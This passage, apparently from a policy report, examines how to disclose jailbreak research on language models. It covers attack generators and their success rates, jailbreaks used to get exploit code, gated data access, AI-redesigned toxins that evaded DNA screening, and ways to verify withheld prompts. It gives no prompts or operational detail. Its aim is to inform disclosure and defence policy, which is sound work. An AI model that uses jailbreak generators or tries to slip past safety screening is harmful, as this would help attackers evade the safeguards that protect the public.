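Governments have also tried to control attack tools, but they restricted the tools that generate attacks rather than the attacks themselves, which is the opposite of publishing a generator and withholding its prompts. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on export controls for weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments.

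The control list defines intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that then takes or changes data or makes a program run externally supplied instructions. The controls cover the technical knowledge for developing intrusion software, and systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. They do not cover intrusion software itself.

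A company could therefore need a licence to export the system that builds and delivers spyware, but not to export a finished copy. This makes some sense because malware crosses borders all the time on infected laptops, and antivirus companies exchange samples of it every day. The systems that produce and control it are fewer, more valuable and easier to trace to a seller. A copy also becomes less useful once antivirus companies recognise it, but the system can produce another.

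Security researchers objected that the wording was much too broad. Ordinary exploits fit the definition of intrusion software, and so do some legitimate programs that modify other software while it runs. They worried more about the control on technical knowledge, because explaining a flaw to a vendor in another country could count as an export. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, Google said it might need thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences to continue its security work. That year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal difficulties.

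The US government dropped that proposal and went back to negotiate. In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted the exchange of technical knowledge for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. They also replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control", so that the rules would cover fewer ordinary security tools. The United States issued its own version in 2021, with a further exception for many cybersecurity exports.

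The arrangement also has a general exemption for software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Someone who posts an attack tool online therefore needs no licence, but someone who sends the same tool privately to a customer abroad might. This rule makes sense for controlling arms dealers, but it would be a poor one for attack generators because it would favour full publication over sharing with a few vetted researchers.

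Wassenaar's controls on intrusion software probably don't cover jailbreaking, since a prompt is ordinary text and the definition was written for programs. The controls show that officials who wanted to limit the supply of attacks considered the generator more important than any single attack it produced. But those officials had professional spyware customers in mind, not people who would copy a prompt from a forum.

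### Exploits written by AI

Most of the evidence on exploit code comes from a time when writing an exploit took an expert days or weeks. Patches have always helped exploit writers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the vendor changed and so where the flaw was. AI systems can now do much of the work. In August 2025, the security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described a system that read the public notice of a flaw and its patch, then wrote and tested an exploit in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar.

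Organisations can't install patches as soon as they are released. In Kenna Security's data, they took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, which update automatically, and around 900 days to fix half of those in their Linux and SAP software. An attacker who can produce an exploit on the day of the patch has most of that time to use it, whether or not a researcher publishes code.

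Researchers publish exploit code for only a small share of flaws, but they often do so quickly. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* counted 63,862 flaws recorded between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 2.6% had a public proof of concept, but for more than half of those flaws, the proof of concept appeared in less than seven days.

The annual number of recorded security flaws has been rising for years. It grew from about 29,000 in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2024, and AI tools that find flaws will probably push it higher.

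That matters even if attackers keep exploiting the same small share of flaws. If, to use invented numbers, the yearly total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers exploit 2% in both years, the number of exploited flaws rises from 1,000 to 2,000.

AI could also raise the share by making exploits easier to write, but that difficulty isn't the only thing holding attackers back. In Kenna Security's data, about 80% of the flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attacks. Attackers may have no use for many flaws, because few people run the affected software or breaking into it gains them nothing.

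A published exploit also saves an attacker less now that a capable model can produce an equivalent for a dollar. But commercial models often refuse to write exploits when the user appears to be planning an attack, so an unskilled attacker may need a jailbreak prompt before AI can replace the published code.

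## Gated access to dangerous data, and checking results without public prompts

Researchers who don't want to publish their jailbreak prompts can still offer gated access, releasing them only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or pass a review. GPTFuzzer's rule about academic email addresses and the password on UniAttack's logs were simple forms of gated access.

An identity check discourages people who don't want to be traceable. Terms of use give the owner grounds to cut off or sue someone who passes the data on. An owner who approves requests by hand can turn people away, while automatic approval lets in anyone who fills in the form. A log of downloads helps the owner investigate a leak. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends gates for AI tools that someone could use to engineer a dangerous pathogen, partly because a gate makes it possible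 to oversee how people use the tool.

### Hugging Face and PhysioNet

Hugging Face leaves most of these choices to whoever uploads a dataset. According to *Gated datasets*, a page of the site's documentation, every dataset is open until its owner turns on access requests. Approval is then automatic by default, so users get the data as soon as they share their personal information. An owner who switches to manual approval decides on each request. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that owners can download a report on access requests and can remove a user at any time. Outsiders can see the names of the files in a gated dataset but can't open them.

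With automatic approval, someone who gives a false name gets the same file as a genuine researcher. In the cost model, the gate raises C, the cost of copying, by perhaps a minute or two. That may put off a few people who would have copied a prompt they came across by chance. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests, has a gate and numbered versions. Maple and colleagues criticize its creators for not weighing the release of the test set against the harm from misuse and cheating.

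PhysioNet, which distributes medical research data, is much stricter. Its best-known collection, MIMIC, contains hospital records with the patients' names removed. Applicants must take a course on research with human subjects, state their institution and, if they are students or postdocs, name their supervisor as a reference. Approval usually takes one to two weeks. Applicants then sign an agreement promising PhysioNet that they won't try to identify anyone in the records, will keep the data secure and won't share access. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* says that each member of a research team must apply separately.

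A supervisor's reference is harder to fake than a name on a form, though neither shows what the applicant intends to do. PhysioNet's access controls are worth the trouble because nobody can regenerate a real patient's records. If a research group restricted access to the output of a public attack generator in the same way, many honest researchers would probably get tired of waiting and run the generator themselves, and rejected applicants could do the same.

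### How gates leak

The best-known leak of gated AI material involved LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In February 2023, Meta offered the models' weights to researchers who applied, and considered each application separately. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights without Meta's permission.

The formula for the chance that someone posts a regenerated prompt also applies to leaks from a gated dataset. If 20 people have access and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. If a signed agreement cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak falls to 2%. But with 1,000 approved users at 0.1% each, it rises to 63%. Gated access protects data best when few people need it, and a popular set of jailbreak prompts might leak even if the owner checked every applicant carefully.

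Revoking a user's access to a dataset on Hugging Face doesn't delete the copy on that user's computer. If the list of prompts is long, the owner could leave a different few out of each user's copy and use the gaps to identify who leaked it. This would help enforce the terms, but the leaked prompts would still be public.

Gated access can also fail when the people running it approve too many requests. Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to check both the customer and the requested sequence. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 companies, 36 sent material. These included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that develops screening practices, and 24 of the 25 other companies.

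A DNA company loses a sale when it refuses an order, so its staff have a reason to approve doubtful customers. A research group gains nothing from handing out its prompts, but it may have only one busy person to read the requests. Both problems are reasons to have a dedicated organisation screen requests.

### Microsoft's redesigned toxins

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft used open-source AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin, so that the new versions might still work but would look unfamiliar to the software that screens DNA orders. They produced thousands of versions, and the screening software missed almost all of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). A US government biosecurity official advised them not to distribute their paper.

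Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the screening companies had a first fix within a week or two. The team then extended the study to 72 proteins. It spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish, and by then the fixes were in wide use. Jailbreaks, by contrast, are often public before anyone has a fix.

The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The team had kept it vague to stop criminals from doing so, and the rejection didn't surprise Horvitz. The team and the journal eventually agreed to publish the paper and leave the sensitive material with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva.

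Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how IBBIS controls access to the material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this indefinitely. By comparison, access to ADVERSA's attack prompts depends on one independent researcher continuing to answer requests.

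The committee approves requests unless it finds a reason not to. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the podcast that people who belong to a recognisable institution, or have a good explanation for not belonging to one, should generally get access. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them.

To decide what to restrict, the team asked how much each item would help someone who could already use the open-source tools. Alexanian thought the redesigned sequences alone might make such a person's life "a bit easier". Adding a record of which sequences the screening software had caught would make it "quite a bit easier", and the complete code might be a real help. This comparison also let the team include a lot of information in the final paper that they had left out of a December 2024 preprint.

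Jacob Beal, who worked on the fixes, took a similar view of people who could replicate the experiment within hours. If they are already in the room, he said in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". But he saw no reason to give everyone else access. Researchers who publish an attack generator and withhold its prompts can make the same argument, but publishing the generator lets many more people produce such prompts themselves.

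The Microsoft team put its code in the most restricted tier, while the Munich group published IHO's code and trained models and withheld only the prompts. Both studies started from open models, but testing the results is harder for toxins. A toxin designer has to get access to the screening software or risk placing orders to learn which sequences escape screening, and then still has to make the protein. The user of an attack generator can see within seconds whether a prompt works on the target model. A record of past successes is therefore harder to replace for toxins, so restricting it gives more protection.

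It's unclear how dangerous the restricted sequences are, because the team never made the proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) found that the updated screening software also held up well against short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools needed no further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better. Another laboratory study, using harmless proteins, suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated screening.

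Wittmann and colleagues still restricted the new data to people approved by IBBIS. The data lists what each tool caught and missed, so it could show an attacker the remaining gaps. They also expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, which makes it hard to say when IBBIS could safely declassify the data.

### The molecules from MegaSyn

In 2021, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected their drug-design software, MegaSyn, towards toxic molecules while preparing a talk for a conference on chemical and biological arms control. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the software proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that it used only public data and generated the nerve agent VX, along with thousands of similar structures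 that it predicted would be even more toxic.

The team published the experiment in 2022 as a warning and withheld the molecules and other operational details. Nobody had made or tested the new molecules, so some of the predictions may have been wrong.

The list of molecules would have saved a chemist with similar software some preparation and a few hours of computing, but none of the work of making a nerve agent. A chemist who couldn't run the software would have gained more. Withholding the list did very little harm to science, because readers didn't need to see the molecules to accept that the software had been easy to redirect.

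| Restricted material | Could an outsider make a substitute? | What the restriction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records on PhysioNet | No | Most of the protection |
| Redesigned toxin sequences at IBBIS | Yes, with skill in protein design | A delay for experts and an obstacle for everyone else |
| IBBIS's record of what screening missed | Only by testing sequences against the screening software | More than restricting the sequences alone |
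| MegaSyn's molecules | Yes, with similar software and public data | A short delay for experts and an obstacle for everyone else |
| Prompts from a public attack generator | Yes, by running the generator | An obstacle mainly for people who would only copy |

The last row applies only if the generator works well against the model the person wants to attack. If finding a prompt took thousands of dollars of searching, restricting access to it would also slow down people with the skill to run the generator.

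### What outsiders can't check

When researchers withhold their prompts and the models' answers, readers have to trust the reported attack success rate, because they can't rerun the prompts or tell whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, was a response to exaggerated jailbreak claims. Many earlier studies counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was too vague to use. StrongREJECT also asks how specific and how convincing the answer is. With each of these qualities on a scale from 0 to 1, the score for an answer is

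(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, gives a useful answer to 20 and a vague one to the other 40. If the useful answers score 0.9 and the vague ones 0.1, the average is 0.22. A study that counted everything except refusals would report 60% success.

Automated judges often count useless answers as harmful. Readers could notice such mistakes in a few minutes if they had the answers, but if researchers publish only the percentage of answers judged harmful, readers have to rely on the researchers' judge.

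When MLCommons tried out published attacks for its benchmark, Maple and colleagues in some cases couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They suggest the original researchers may have defined success differently, judged the models' answers in another way or attacked weaker models. If the original answers were available, someone could score them all by the same definition and rule out at least some of these explanations.

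Even people who can read the answers disagree about how serious they are. Nine MLCommons reviewers scored the same 40 answers, and their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer broke the rules but only 0.63 on how much it would help someone cause harm (1 would presumably be perfect agreement). A single reviewer labelled the other 819 answers in the set. Forty answers is a small sample, but the gap is a reason for caution when a research group grades the severity of its own withheld results.

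A public generator partly makes up for the withheld prompts, because outsiders can run it on the same requests, read the new answers and see whether they get a similar success rate. JBDistill, another benchmarking project, generates new prompts so that developers can't train their models on the old ones.

But a rerun may not show whether the original result was right. At best, IHO succeeded on 37 of 40 requests against GLM-5.3-Flash. If an outsider got 32 of 40, the gap could be due to chance, a change in the model or a mistake in the original study. The outsider would need the original prompts and answers to find out which.

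### Why MLCommons withholds almost everything

Under the disclosure policy in Maple and colleagues' paper on its benchmark, MLCommons withholds the prompts, templates and code, the list of published attacks it used, and most details of the automated judge. It publishes the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and an overall grade for each model. It reports results for each type of harm or attack only as averages across all the models.

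One of their reasons is misuse, which exact prompts and reusable templates would make cheaper.

Their other main reason would apply even if every prompt were harmless. Developers could cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by training a model on the published prompts. If the judge's details were public, a developer could also tune a model's answers to score well. Maple and colleagues cite an assessment that found most public benchmarks have almost no useful life.

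The risk of cheating is a reason to withhold the prompts even from AI developers. Combined with the risk of misuse, it leaves very few people who can see them.

Withholding prompts does little to prevent cheating if a research group publishes its attack generator, because a developer can run the generator and train a model on thousands of similar prompts. MLCommons avoids this problem by withholding the code too, but its protection is incomplete because it took the 264 plain requests from a public practice set of about 12,000. A developer could have trained on all of them, though not on the rewritten versions used as attacks. MLCommons intends to switch to its private set in later releases.

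Keeping the prompts secret also limited which models MLCommons could test. Anyone who tests a commercial chatbot sends the prompts to the company that runs it. MLCommons chose open-weight models partly because it could control what happened to the data, so its results don't cover closed commercial models.

Maple and colleagues give a separate reason for not publishing each model's results for each type of harm. They think figures this sensitive should come with a margin of error, and their judge isn't yet accurate enough for them to give a reliable one.

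The auditors and researchers whom MLCommons trusts with the prompts can also examine the answers, human labels and scores. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. This review could catch programming mistakes, but having an independent group rescore the answers would be a stronger check. The paper's disclosure section doesn't explain how an outsider would become authorised, whereas IBBIS tells rejected applicants what they failed on.

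### Proving that withheld data hasn't changed

An auditor who receives a private archive a year after publication may wonder whether the researchers have altered it since. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) suggests using a cryptographic commitment to address this. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested several AI models for 41 kinds of security weakness and divided the material into two tiers.

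The public tier contains the test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. The restricted tier contains the complete transcripts, which Schwarz shares with peer reviewers and the affected AI companies. Academics who want to build defences have no regular way to get them. (The restricted tier also includes a list matching models to companies, which is odd because the paper names the models.)

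To make a commitment, a researcher runs the archive through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter in the archive produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. The researcher publishes

c = H(r, archive)

where H is the hash function and r is a long random number that stays secret for now. An auditor who later receives the archive and r can repeat the calculation. If the result matches c, the archive is the one the researcher had at the time of publication.

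The random number prevents people from testing guesses. Without it, someone could run a research group's public generator, hash each new prompt, and compare the results with the group's published hashes of its withheld prompts. A match would identify a prompt that the group had already found to work.

Committing to each attempt separately, with its own random number, would allow spot checks. An auditor could wait until the commitments were public, pick 20 of the claimed successes at random and ask to see only those. If a share b of the claimed successes are false, the chance of finding at least one is

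1 − (1 − b)^20

An auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen prompts has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false claim if a tenth of the claims are false, but only a 33% chance if 2% are. A small sample would therefore expose serious exaggeration without giving the auditor most of the prompts. The researchers would also have to commit to their failed attempts and let the auditor sample those, because an archive of successes alone can't confirm a success rate.

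PhysioNet already lets approved users check that they have the same data as everyone else. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News*, its download software compares every file with a published checksum, a short string calculated from the file.

Schwarz offers the commitment only to reviewers and the affected companies. Printing it in the paper would be safer for readers, and they couldn't recover the prompts from it. It would also establish the commitment's date, so that someone who gained access years later could make the same check.

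A commitment can't show that the data was honest, because a researcher could invent a transcript and then commit to it. To catch that, an auditor has to rerun some of the prompts, which is fairly easy on an open-weight model because the old version remains available. A company may have changed or withdrawn a hosted model in the meantime, in which case a failed prompt proves very little. Researchers would therefore do better to arrange the audit before they publish, so that the auditor can test the prompts before they stop working.
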